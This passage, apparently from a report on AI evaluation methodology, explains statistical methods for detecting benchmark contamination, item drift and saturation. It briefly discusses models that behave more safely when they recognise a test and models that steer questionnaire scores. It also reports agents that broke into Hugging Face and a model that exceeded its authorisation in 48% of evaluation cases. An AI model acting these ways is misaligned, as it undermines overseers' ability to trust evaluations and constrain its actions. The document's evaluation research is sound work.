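Lord's test and the robust z compare two calibrations, but an item bank in constant use produces a stream of them. Veerkamp and Glas (2000), in *Detection of Known Items in Adaptive Testing with a Statistical Quality Control*, borrowed a solution from factory quality control, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart mentioned earlier. For the Rasch model, the chart for an item after batch g of test-takers is:

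S(g) = max{0, S(g − 1) + (b₁ − b_g)/SE − k}

Here b₁ is the difficulty from the first calibration, b_g is that from batch g, and SE is the standard error of the difference. The constant k stops ordinary noise from accumulating, and S starts at zero and never falls below it. The statistician flags the item once S exceeds a limit, h. Glas reports in *Item Parameter Estimation and Item Fit Analysis* that Veerkamp used k = 0.5 and h = 5 successfully. With those values and 20 models per batch, the example item would add about 1.4 (1.9 − 0.5) to S with each new batch and cross the limit at the fourth, after 80 new models.

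For items that also differ in discrimination, Glas adds a second term, (a₁ − a_g)/SE, because a leaked item should become less discriminating as well as easier. If test-takers of all abilities already know the answer, passing is weaker evidence of ability.

Glas tested this version on simulated adaptive tests with a bank of 100 items, 20 of which became easier after the pretest. Each batch had 1,000 test-takers who answered 50 items each, or about 500 answers per item on average. With k = 1 and h = 5, he obtained these results:

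| Fall in difficulty (logits) | Drifting items flagged by batch 1 | By batch 2 | By batch 3 | By batch 4 | Stable items flagged by batch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0% | 20% | 40% | 35% | 5% |
| 0.40 | 25% | 50% | 55% | 65% | 9% |
| 0.60 | 20% | 75% | 95% | 99% | 10% |

A fall of 0.60 in an item's difficulty would raise its pass rate from 50% to about 65%, and the chart eventually detected nearly all such items. A fall of 0.20 would raise the pass rate from 50% to 55%, and most of those items went undetected even after 4,000 test-takers.

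Later methods refine the same idea. *A Sequential Procedure for Detecting Compromised Items in the Item Pool* uses a series of hypothesis tests with a cut-off that limits the error rate. *Sequential Generalized Likelihood Ratio Tests for Online Item Monitoring* (Kang, 2022) monitors several item parameters jointly and reports better performance than existing methods. *Item pool quality control in educational testing* models an abrupt change at an unknown time, which a leak or a curriculum change could cause. All of them work best with a steady supply of test-takers, which AI evaluators lack. When the first calibration is small, a CUSUM chart also risks false alarms. Any error in b₁ enters every later comparison, so a stable item whose first estimate was too high could eventually set off the alarm.

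### Pooling items when models are scarce

An evaluator who cannot get more models can instead average the changes in difficulty across items. This can show whether the published prompts have become easier as a group, but not which ones leaked. If 30 items all drifted like the example item, averaging would divide the standard error by √30. With 20 models in each calibration, z would rise from 1.9 to about 10.6.

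That figure is too optimistic because it assumes that the errors in the 30 estimates are independent and that the models' abilities are known exactly. The same 20 models answer every item, and models that share training data or ancestry may make the same mistakes. If the errors had a correlation of 0.1, z would be about 5.4, and with a correlation of 0.3 it would be about 3.4. An error in the average ability of the new models is worse, because it shifts all 30 difficulties by the same amount and doesn't average out.

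Scores on the public and probe items must also change with ability in the same way. If the public items are more discriminating, a safer model can produce a gap between its scores on the two sets even if no items have leaked. Checking this takes more models than evaluators usually have. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared two pairs of AI benchmarks by fitting a line to the scores of models that had taken both. A slope of 1 means that one benchmark is harder or easier than the other by a constant amount. The pairs had seven and six models in common, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differed from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 models, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same.

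### A simulation with safety prompts

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, applied DIF methods to safety prompts, but to compare languages rather than to track changes over time. They gave 315 English prompts and their translations into nine languages to 61 model configurations (16 models at up to four output randomness settings), ten times each. A prompt shows DIF if, for example, it is harder in Swahili than its difficulty in English and the general effect of Swahili would predict.

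Nobody knows which real prompts have DIF, so the team also simulated answers with DIF planted in some prompts. They kept the dimensions of the real data and set a = 1 throughout. The typical planted shift was 0.46 logits, enough to change a pass rate from 50% to 61%. They flagged a prompt if the difference was statistically significant and the estimated shift exceeded 0.5 logits. This caught about 32% to 40% of the shifted prompts and wrongly flagged about 11% of the others.

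The hit rate, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a lower bound, is low partly because the planted shift was smaller than the threshold for flagging it. A shift of 1.39 would be much easier to detect. The false alarms are a bigger problem because, if 20 prompts in a test of 200 had shifted, these rates would produce about 7 correct flags and 20 false ones. The simulation also drew the 61 abilities independently, but in the real data different settings of the same model had almost identical abilities, so the real answers contain less information than the simulated ones.

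The team's main purpose was to check how they chose anchors. They had first tried a standard method that repeatedly removes items with DIF, but it left no anchors at all. They then ranked the prompts by a version of Lord's statistic and kept the 40 that differed least between languages. The simulation showed how many of those 40 had in fact shifted:

| Prompts with a planted shift | Shifted anchors, if the shifts went both ways equally | Shifted anchors, if all the shifts went one way |
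|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% |

Contamination should resemble the right-hand column, since a leak makes items easier, not harder. When half the prompts had shifted in one direction, the procedure did worse than choosing anchors at random. Bechger's arithmetic test has the same ambiguity on a smaller scale, because when two clusters are the same size, there is no majority to treat as stable.

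The Mantel-Haenszel method worked poorly on the real data. It gave no result for about 32% of the prompt-language combinations, because too few models fell into some score groups, and the ETS scheme put nearly all the rest in category C. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to large overall differences between languages, which the ETS thresholds were not designed for. Comparing old models with much safer new ones could run into the same problem.

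### Random assignment of public and withheld items

Publication history shows which items are stable more reliably than models' answers do, provided that the published and unpublished items were equally hard to begin with. Randomisation can ensure this on average. For example, an evaluator writes and reviews 200 prompts, then randomly picks 100 to publish and withholds the rest. Each new model is tested on both sets, with the withheld prompts serving as unscored probe items.

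Since every prompt had the same chance of landing in either set, neither set is systematically harder for any model. The evaluator needs only one model and doesn't need to know any values of a or b. The sets will still differ somewhat by chance, but the standard error accounts for that.

Suppose the model passes 65% of the public prompts and 50% of the withheld ones. Then:

z = (0.65 − 0.50) / √(0.65 × 0.35/100 + 0.50 × 0.50/100) ≈ 2.2

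This is reasonable evidence that publication made the public prompts easier for this model, but the test is not very powerful. If the true gap were 15 points, a test of this size would reach the 1.96 threshold only about 58% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 166 prompts in each set.

With only 10 withheld prompts, the same pass rates would give a z of about 0.9, which is almost no evidence. Adding public prompts hardly helps, since even 1,000 of them would leave z below 1. With 100 public prompts, the evaluator would need about 70 withheld ones to reach a z of 1.96 at these pass rates. Running each of the 10 withheld prompts many times would average out the model's randomness, but if those prompts happened to be unusually hard, repetition would not correct for that.

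The evaluator can reduce chance differences between the sets by randomising within each topic, so that hacking prompts, for example, are split evenly. This also deals with the kind of drift Bock and his co-authors found, because extra training on hacking should affect both sets alike. Prompts built from the same template should stay in the same set, or a leaked public prompt could help a model answer a withheld one. The number of templates then matters more than the number of prompts.

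An evaluator cannot randomise a benchmark that is already public, so the example at the start needed an older model for comparison. The new model passed 90% of the old prompts and 65% of the new ones, a gap of 1.58 logits, while the older model passed 60% of both. If the four pass rates are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is about 0.71 logits, and z is again about 2.2. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 20 new prompts. Any measured gap between public and private items also depends on how comparable the items were before publication.

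### Telling the causes apart

Even with random assignment, comparing the two sets cannot reveal a shift that affects both equally. Suppose a model recognises that it is being tested and becomes more cautious, which adds 1 logit to its chance of passing every prompt. Pass rates of 65% and 50% become about 83% and 73%. The comparison measures only the gap, which stays at 0.62 logits. In percentage points, the gap shrinks from 15 to 10, so an evaluator who tracks percentages might wrongly conclude that contamination had eased. Costa found a similar problem of scale when comparing MMLU with a harder version, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 in logits but 1.31 in raw percentages, so the benchmarks appeared to differ by a roughly constant amount only in logits.

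Old models provide another check. If an evaluator has kept the exact weights of an old model and its score changes on the same prompts, the change must come from the testing procedure or from chance. Four possible causes of a rising score should leave the following traces:

| Cause | Public items | Withheld probe items | Old models, run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination of public items | Easier for the new model | No change | No change, if training ended before publication |
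| Saturation | New models pass nearly all | New models pass nearly all, unless the probes are harder | Same scores as before, below the ceiling |
| Uniform change of behaviour | Pass rate rises | Rises by the same amount in logits | No change |
| Changed grader | Pass rate rises | Rises too, if the grader treats both sets alike | Pass rate rises |

To check for a changed grader, the evaluator doesn't have to rerun the old models, because regrading their stored answers isolates the grader's effect. This check matters even when only scores on the public items have shifted. Many graders are language models, and a new one might grade answers to the public prompts differently because it was trained on those prompts. That would look like contamination in the first two columns, but the old models' scores on the public prompts would also change when regraded.

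A uniform change in behaviour looks the same in the table whether the model has become safer everywhere or only behaves better when it recognises a test. A leak of the withheld prompts along with the public ones, for example through a developer's servers, would also look the same. Human testing has a milder version of this problem. Glas (2003), in *Quality control of online calibration in computerized assessment*, concluded that drift tests are good at showing that an item has changed but may not show which of its parameters changed.

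When pass rates are close to 100%, even substantial contamination can go unnoticed unless the withheld prompts include some that current models still fail. Suppose a model passes 99% of 100 public prompts and 97% of 100 withheld ones. The gap is about 1.1 logits, nearly twice as large as the gap between 65% and 50%, but the model failed one public prompt and three withheld ones, so z is only about 1. At the same pass rates, the evaluator would need around 375 prompts in each set for z to reach 1.96.

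## Evidence on contamination from public, private and altered items

Some recent models have plainly been trained on their test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. Across 20 benchmarks, some of these models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were missing from their input. When the team gave the leaked questions zero credit, some scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. Verbatim recall is strong evidence of exposure, but a model that cannot recite a question may still have benefited from training on it.

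A high score on its own is weak evidence of contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment with one 7-billion-parameter model. After training on 15,000 clean examples, it averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. After training on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks, it averaged 53.3%. The leak nearly doubled its score on one mathematics competition and made no difference on another. But a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%, a larger gain than the leak produced. To distinguish contamination from the effect of more clean training, an evaluator needs something to compare the public items with.

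### A balanced split

Random assignment of items to a public and a private set would provide that comparison. Meta's Grounded Integration Measure, a benchmark of 820 original reasoning problems, comes close. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, divided the problems into 615 to publish and 205 to keep private. They call the split balanced, and the estimated difficulties of the two sets have almost the same distribution. (The private problems count towards the main score, so they are not probe items in the strict sense.)

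The team fitted a version of the two-parameter model that handles partial credit and adjusts for how lenient each AI judge is. They then held the difficulties and discriminations fixed and estimated ability twice for each of 47 configurations, once from the public problems and once from the private ones. A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as how long it reasons before answering. The two estimates correlated at 0.97. The gap between them had a median size of about 0.13 logits and was below about 0.45 for 95% of configurations.

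All 820 problems were still private when the team ran these tests, so no model could have trained on them. The gaps therefore show how far apart two balanced sets can be without contamination, but they do not show that the split would detect a leak. This baseline is still valuable because it can only be collected before the problems are published. Because the problems were private, the frozen difficulties also come from models that had not memorised them.

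Patel and colleagues plan to review any future model whose gap exceeds twice its standard error. Their baseline suggests that this rule will raise many false alarms. The 95% interval for a model's ability on all 820 problems is about ±0.05 logits. If the public and private problems are equally informative, the same formula gives a standard error of about 0.06 for the gap and a threshold of about 0.12. Around half of the uncontaminated configurations exceeded that threshold.

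One likely reason is that the formula counts five judges' marks for the same answer as independent evidence. If five marks gave no more information than one, the threshold would rise to about 0.26, but more than 5% of the clean configurations would still exceed it. The rule also ignores the direction of the gap, although a leak of the public problems should only favour the public side.

An evaluator could use the clean gaps to set a threshold and investigate only public-side advantages above 0.45 logits. That is a large effect on this benchmark, where several models gained 0.6 to 0.9 logits when the team raised their reasoning setting from low to high. A leak would need to have at least half that effect to stand out.

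### Rewritten questions with a control bank

For a benchmark that is already public, an evaluator can instead rewrite the questions and check whether a model does worse on the new wording. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, did this for 200 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K and 200 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. Each question had two new versions with the same facts, numbers and answer. For the science questions, they left the four answer options unchanged.

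A rewrite may be harder than the original for reasons unrelated to memory, so the gap between them has two parts:

observed gap = effect of exposure + effect of rewriting

To estimate the effect of rewriting, Opoku and Banahene composed a control bank of 60 arithmetic and 40 science questions that had never been public, and rewrote those too. Since no model could have seen either version, any gap on the control bank comes from the rewriting or from chance. They assume that rewriting has the same effect on the public questions to within a margin, ρ, which they set at 2 percentage points. If the observed gap lies between L and U, and the control gap between L_c and U_c, then the effect of exposure lies between:

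L − U_c − ρ and U − L_c + ρ

They claim an advantage from exposure only if both this interval and the one for the observed gap exclude zero. Suppose a model does 10 points better on the public wording, give or take 4, and 1 point better on the control bank's original wording, give or take 6. The effect of exposure could then range from 6 − 7 − 2 = −3 points to 14 + 5 + 2 = 21 points. Because this range includes zero, they would not claim an advantage, even though the observed gap is clearly above zero.

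Five open models took both tests. The ten gaps ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and none satisfied the rule. This is weak reassurance, because when Opoku and Banahene simulated a 10-point advantage, the rule detected it in only 5% of audits on the arithmetic problems and 11% on the science questions. With no simulated advantage, the false-positive rate was at most 0.4%. Raising the detection rate for arithmetic to 58% would take 800 audited problems and a control bank of 200. Opoku and Banahene have registered a larger audit but have not yet run it.

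The control bank is small, but it is better than having no control. In a second version of the science test, where models answered with a letter, two of the five models scored 8.8 points higher on the original wording of the control questions than on the rewrites. Without a control, a reader could easily mistake a gap of that size on a public benchmark for contamination.

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) examines more fully how much wording matters. The team's tool, BenchDrift, rewrites a problem in many ways, such as making it more polite, renaming things in it or addressing it to an artist or a chef. A second language model discards any version whose correct answer has changed. The team ran eight models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 remaining versions per problem.

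Rewording the problems changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems as published. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording but only 38.2% in every wording. Across all models and benchmarks, the share solved in at least one wording exceeded the share solved in every wording by an average of 74.7 percentage points.

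That figure exaggerates the effect of a typical rewrite, because a problem counts as failed if the model fails any one of its 20 rewordings. A model with an independent 5% chance of failing each rewording would fail at least one of the 20 on 64% of problems. In the CleanScore audit, each model did better on one wording than another for 35 to 83 of the 200 arithmetic problems, but the differences mostly cancelled out and the average gap was never more than 4.5 points.

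However, the changes do not always cancel. In all twelve cases where a model's published score was above 60%, the model lost more correct answers than it gained when the problems were reworded. Strong models have more correct answers to lose, so a strong model can look contaminated on this measure when it is not. The three benchmarks are also public, so some of the lost answers may have depended on memory of the original wording. Thakur and colleagues had no questions that had never been public, so they could not tell these explanations apart.

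### What a rewrite misses

A model that has memorised a question may also recognise a paraphrase of it. To measure this, Opoku and Banahene deliberately contaminated four small models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They picked 100 of the 200 arithmetic problems at random, trained each model on them along with other material, and held back the remaining 100. They repeated the training four times per model and compared the change on the leaked problems with the change on the held-back ones.

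The leak raised scores by an average of 25 points on the leaked wording and 19 points on paraphrases that the models had never seen. An audit that compares originals with paraphrases would show only the 6-point difference, missing an estimated 76% of the effect (95% interval: 50% to 113%). One model, StableLM-2-1.6B, gained 18 points on the leaked wording and 21 on the paraphrases, so the audit would have shown a difference in the wrong direction.

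The result was starker on the science questions. A model trained on the questions with their correct answers gained 49 points on the original wording and 51 on rewrites that kept the same answer options. When Opoku and Banahene also reworded the options, the gain fell to 24 points, about half as large.

This experiment also indirectly tests probe items. The 100 held-back problems are new to the model, not reworded versions of old ones, and comparing them with the leaked problems shows the full 25-point gap. With 100 problems in each set, a gap that large would be about 3.5 standard errors from zero. Writing new questions should therefore reveal more than rewording old ones. The difference is probably larger for a test of refusals, since a reworded harmful request still calls for a refusal.

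The 25 points are less clear-cut because training damaged the models' general arithmetic but hurt their performance on the leaked problems less. OLMo-2-1B, which showed the largest effect at 46 points, lost 34 points on its held-back problems in one run. A leak in ordinary training, among far more data, might do less harm to performance on the other problems and produce a smaller gap.

Leaks can also raise a model's scores on questions that did not leak. In an earlier experiment, Opoku and Banahene trained two even smaller models on half of a bank of 120 arithmetic problems. In one of them, the advantage of the public wording over rewrites rose by a clear 2 points, but it was no larger for the problems in the training data than for the rest. The model seems to have learned the style of the whole bank. If probe items share that style, scores on them rise too, and the gap understates the leak.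 *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) presents a statistical theory for auditing partly leaked benchmarks, but it has to assume that no such spillover occurs.

Paraphrase comparisons work better with a reference model known to be clean. Opoku and Banahene cite a reanalysis by Xiao and Cheng (2026) of 74 models whose training data were known. Relative to a clean base model, training on the test set widened the gap between original and paraphrased questions by 18.7 points, while training on the benchmark's legitimate practice questions hardly changed it. On the HellaSwag benchmark, even clean models had a gap of about 21 points, so a large raw gap is not enough to show contamination. Qin and colleagues' findings complicate this approach, because a public base model may itself have been trained on the test.

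An alternative that takes more work is to write a whole new benchmark to match the old one, as GSM1k does for GSM8K. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) reports that the problems were matched on how many people solve them, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Opoku and Banahene report that some model families did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while others did about equally well. Comparing scores on the two benchmarks measures a model's dependence on the old benchmark as a whole, including its style, and not only its memory of particular questions.

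### Planted markers and wrong answer keys

All these comparisons rely on differences in difficulty, which can have causes other than contamination. An answer that a model could hardly have produced without seeing the test is a more direct sign of exposure.

In *DyePack*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) plant such answers in a benchmark before its release. They add a trigger phrase, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!", to some of the questions and mark the same randomly chosen option as correct in each of them. A model that trains on the published test learns to pick that option when the phrase appears. The method is named after the dye packs that banks hide among banknotes.

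The evaluator uses several triggers, each with its own random target, and checks whether the model's most common answer to each trigger is the target. An uncontaminated model can match a target only by luck. With K options and B triggers, its number of matches follows a binomial distribution:

P(at least m matches) = Σ (from j = m to B) C(B, j) × (1/K)^j × (1 − 1/K)^(B − j)

C(B, j) is the number of ways to choose j triggers out of B. With ten options and eight triggers, the chance of seven or more matches is about 7 in 10 million. The calculation assumes nothing about how difficult the questions are or which options the model prefers, because the evaluator drew the targets at random.

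Cheng and colleagues trained five open models on marked versions of two multiple-choice benchmarks. With eight triggers, every contaminated model matched at least seven targets and no clean model matched more than one. The main experiment exposed each model to the test set once but did not mix in other data, so accidental exposure during ordinary training could leave a fainter trace.

Marker items, like probe items, should not count towards the score, but they reveal a leak only if the model has seen them, whereas probe items must be unseen. Markers must be added before a benchmark is published, so they cannot help with benchmarks already in circulation. A developer who notices the trigger phrases could also remove those items and train on the rest.

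Markers would need some adaptation for a safety test. If the only possible outcomes are refusing and complying, K is 2, and a clean model has a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight targets. About half the targets would also be compliance, so the published test would contain examples of models helping with harmful requests, and detecting contamination would depend on the model complying with such requests. An evaluator could instead use a harmless target, such as the opening words of a refusal. Cheng and colleagues did something similar with open-ended instructions, sorting responses into ten groups by how they begin. With six triggers, they identified all the contaminated models at a false-positive rate of 0.127%.

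Benchmarks also contain wrong answers that nobody planted. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for them in seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items. They fitted an extended version of the two-parameter model with a floor, c, and a ceiling, d:

P(pass) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The floor is the pass rate of a very weak model, and the ceiling is the pass rate of a very strong one. For each item, the test compared the best fits with the ceiling fixed at 1 and at 0. If a ceiling of 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to agree with the answer key, which suggests that the key is wrong. Of the 200 items the test ranked most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled, according to reference labels assigned by a strong language model.

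A model that has learned a benchmark's labels should agree with those labels even when they are wrong. Land and Bikel's panel included six reward models, which score other models' responses and supply feedback for training. On benchmarks for judging which response is better, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the other reward models.

This model's training data came from public collections of preferences that overlap with the benchmarks' sources, so it may have seen some of the items. Land and Bikel describe another possible explanation, benchmark-specific over-optimisation. Published benchmarks can influence which synthetic data developers generate and which model versions they keep, so a model can learn a benchmark's quirks without training on its items. The answers alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and the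 developer has not released the model's training data.

Wrong answer keys are weaker evidence than planted markers because nobody chose them at random, so there is no known rate at which an uncontaminated model's answers would match them. Many come from mechanical rules, such as treating a response as correct because it satisfies a formatting constraint. A model that happens to favour the same surface features would match the errors without having been trained on them.

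### Inference from response patterns

Finding contamination in ordinary test results would take less work than writing new items or planting anything. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, tried to do this using results from 12 models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They used neural networks to fit the same four-parameter model and examined the floor, c, often called the guessing parameter. Many items had unusually high values of c, which they interpret as a sign that the content or answers may have been in the models' training data.

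A weak model should not pass a hard item unless it has seen the answer, but it will also pass an easy one. Suppose a model at θ = −2 passes an item 95% of the time and stronger models nearly always pass. An item with no guessing and a very low difficulty (c = 0, a = 1, b = −5) fits this pattern, and so does an item of ordinary difficulty with a high floor (c = 0.95, a = 1, b = 0). Twelve models are too few to distinguish between the two.

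Badly written items can have the same effect. If the correct option is always the longest, or the wrong ones are absurd, weak models will pass without having seen the items before. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice formats may raise the guessing parameter. Difficulty also seems to matter, because the three benchmarks with the highest average guessing parameters in their rankings (ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU) were also the three easiest. GPQA Diamond, which is multiple-choice but hard, ranked in the middle for guessing.

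The parameter also has a single value per item for all models, although contamination can differ from model to model. If one of 12 models had seen a question, its unexpected pass would barely change the floor for the whole group. The method was not tested on models with known contamination, so its accuracy is unknown.

Comparing groups of models does not conclusively show whether items are contaminated either. The audit *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) compared three model families with Llama models and found at least slight to moderate DIF in 30% to 45% of MMLU questions.

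Developers train their models on different data and in different ways, so some questions will be relatively easy for one model family even if no questions have leaked.

Item difficulty also complicates estimates of how much a leak has raised a score. Braun considers ranking a benchmark's items by how familiar they appear to a model, then comparing its accuracy on the most and least familiar quarters. The comparison is biased because easy items tend to be shorter and more formulaic, and probably appear online more often. A model could therefore do better on familiar items only because they are easier.

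Braun proposes matching the items by difficulty. A panel of reference models answers every item. These models either predate the benchmark or have verifiably clean training data. An item's difficulty is measured by the share of the panel that passes it, or by an IRT estimate from the panel's answers. The evaluator then resamples the two quarters so that their difficulty distributions match, and compares accuracy again. If a model passes 90% of the familiar items and 60% of the unfamiliar ones, and the panel passes 80% and 50%, difficulty could explain the model's whole 30-point gap.

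Matching helps only if the familiarity ranking is sound, and Braun's results show that this is hard to achieve. Braun's method trains a linear classifier on a model's internal activity to separate suspect items from reference items, and corrects for differences in their text. It detected nothing in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. In one audit, the p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction, which varied more than the chance variation it was meant to be tested against.

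### Knowing what an item measures

A model can also do well on a test by knowing how the test works, without remembering any particular item. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, the questionnaire study mentioned earlier, measures this kind of knowledge. The 21 models matched items to the traits they measure with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.94, while guessing among five traits would give about 0.2. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to answer each item so as to get a particular score, it missed by an average of 0.10 points, compared with 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale.

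The models reproduced the wording less accurately. When they were given only a questionnaire's name and an item's number, their text had an average similarity of 0.31 to the real item. A short definition of the trait scored 0.32, so on average the models reproduced no more than the gist. GPT-5 scored 0.56 and filled in a missing keyword 79% of the time, compared with an average of 39%.

These results show that models could steer their scores, but not that they do so without being asked. It is also unclear how much of their knowledge of what the items measure comes from contamination, since anyone who understands English can guess that "I see myself as someone who is reserved" concerns extraversion. Newly written items would help separate memory from understanding, because a model that classified them just as well would not need to have seen the originals.

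But if it did classify them equally well, probe items would not solve the evaluator's problem, because a model that understands what a safety test rewards can apply that knowledge to both new and old prompts. Models might learn this from descriptions of evaluations as well as from the items themselves.

### Evidence from safety items

Researchers have tested only three of the detection methods above, the rewrites, the planted markers and the internal classifier, on models deliberately trained on test items. The markers identified every contaminated model. The rewrites missed a substantial share of the effect, and CleanScore's decision rule was inconclusive for one of the contaminated models, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The classifier detected no contamination. None of these tests used safety prompts.

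Land and Bikel's audit includes safety items, in which a model has to choose between a suitable and an unsuitable response to a sensitive request. Before fitting their model, Land and Bikel removed 359 of the 1,050 items in one safety subset (34%), compared with about 9% overall. Every generative model gave the same answer to most of the items removed across the benchmarks, so those items can't be used to tell which models have seen them. Many of them were clear-cut safety cases.

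The most direct comparison of public and new safety prompts involves guardrails, models that screen prompts for harmful requests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B was 91.0% accurate on 1,300 prompts from published datasets but 33.8% accurate on 145 prompts written for the study. This gap of 57 points, or about 3.0 logits, is far larger than any in the GIM baseline, though the two scales are not strictly comparable.

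The study suggests overfitting to public benchmarks and possible contamination. But its public prompts are openly harmful, while its new ones disguise harmful requests in professional language. A guardrail that had never seen either set could do much worse on the disguised requests. The study also compares how much accuracy drops for each guardrail, which is more informative because harder prompts should lower every model's accuracy. But guardrails may also differ, for reasons unrelated to leaks, in how well they handle disguised requests.

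A better comparison would meet Braun's standard that someone who sees only an item's text can do no better than chance at guessing which set it came from. An evaluator can check this before testing any model by training a simple text classifier to separate the old prompts from the new ones. The guardrail prompts would almost certainly fail this check. Probe items that passed might still differ from the old prompts in difficulty, but style or topic would be a much less likely explanation for a gap in results between the two sets.

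## Evidence on saturation and drift from repeated testing

An evaluator can compare public and private items in a single session. Running the same test for a year or more also produces a record of scores, which might show when the test became too easy or when its items began to drift. That record is hard to interpret because the models, the items and the grader may all have changed during that time.

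### Information near the ceiling

An item provides little information about a model whose ability is far above the item's difficulty. For example, an item with a = 1 and b = 0 provides about one fourteenth as much information about a model at θ = 4 as about a model at θ = 0.

Many models score near the ceiling on some safety tests. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues written by people, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time. On HarmBench, 19 models did. No model scored above 95% on AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench or the biology questions of WMDP, so the ceiling is a problem for only some benchmarks.

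The ability estimates of those 67 models range from 1.19 to 6.06, and Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that IRT can separate models whose raw scores look alike. Part of that spread is real. A raw score of 0.957 means 43 unsafe responses in 1,000 and a score of 0.999 means one, a difference far too large to be chance. But the raw scores already contain most of this information. IRT and the raw scores rank the models in nearly the same order on every benchmark (the rank correlation is at least 0.97). Much of the apparent gain in resolution comes from stretching the top of the scale, since converting the raw scores to logits is enough to put 0.957 and 0.999 about 3.8 units apart.

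Neighbouring models at the top of the ranking differ by very few items. A model with one unsafe response and a model with three differ by two items in 1,000. An automated judge graded the responses, so two grading errors could account for the difference.

The highest estimates also depend on a prior assumption. Without one, a model that passed every item would have infinite ability. Spagliardi and colleagues assume that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which pulls extreme estimates towards zero. Their estimating equation can be rearranged to show how hard it pulls:

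θ = Σ a(1 − P), over all items, − Σ a, over the items the model failed

The first sum is the number of failures the fitted model predicts, and the second is the number that occurred, both weighted by discrimination. If a were 1 for every item, the fit would predict about seven failures for a model at θ = 6.06 that had only one. A wider prior would have given this model an even higher θ, so 6.06 depends on the prior as well as on the model's answers.

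A small fraction of each benchmark's items is enough to rank models almost as the full benchmark does. When software picked the most informative items for each model, 51 of the 1,000 Anthropic Red Team items produced a ranking of ten held-out models that had a correlation of 0.91 with the full-test ranking, against 0.78 for 51 random items. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 items gave the same agreement. This makes testing much cheaper, but a leak of a few dozen items could distort a ranking if they happened to be the informative ones.

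### How quickly tests saturate

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, went from nearly unsolved to saturated in 14 months. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem no AI had solved (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*).

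The two scores come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. A model that solves a problem still fails it if the answer key is wrong, so the corrections may explain part of the rise, but they can't explain most of it. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to pass in 2025, a score of 5% on the whole set would have meant less than 9% on the rest.

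The best score rose by about 6.6 logits. At that pace, the best model's chance of passing an item with a = 1 would rise from 12% to 88% in eight to nine months. An evaluator who spent a year collecting answers to calibrate such an item would finish after the item had stopped being useful.

Safety tests can saturate even faster. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, describes a new evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI built the evaluation after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, exceeded its authorisation 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

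OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, and it may well be. A model could also get this result because it recognised the test or had been trained on similar scenarios. A model that rarely misbehaves could also show no violations. With a true violation rate of 3%, it would have about a 5% chance of showing none in 100 independent cases. The evaluation can no longer distinguish GPT-6 Astra from an even safer successor.

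An average score does not show which items have become too easy. For each item it studied from MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calculated the average share of credit that models earned and the correlation between success on that item and the score on all the others. A substantial proportion of 1,000 MMLU-Pro items were very easy for 72 models released after June 2024, even though the benchmark was designed to be difficult.

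The paper's analysis of MMLU used 66 older models, from before November 2023, so the difficulties of MMLU and MMLU-Pro are not comparable. MMLU-Pro had a smaller proportion of poorly discriminating items, which suggests that careful item writing does not prevent saturation. The paper also mentions RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for toxic text that by 2023 no longer distinguished between several versions of GPT. Researchers continued to use it widely after 2024.

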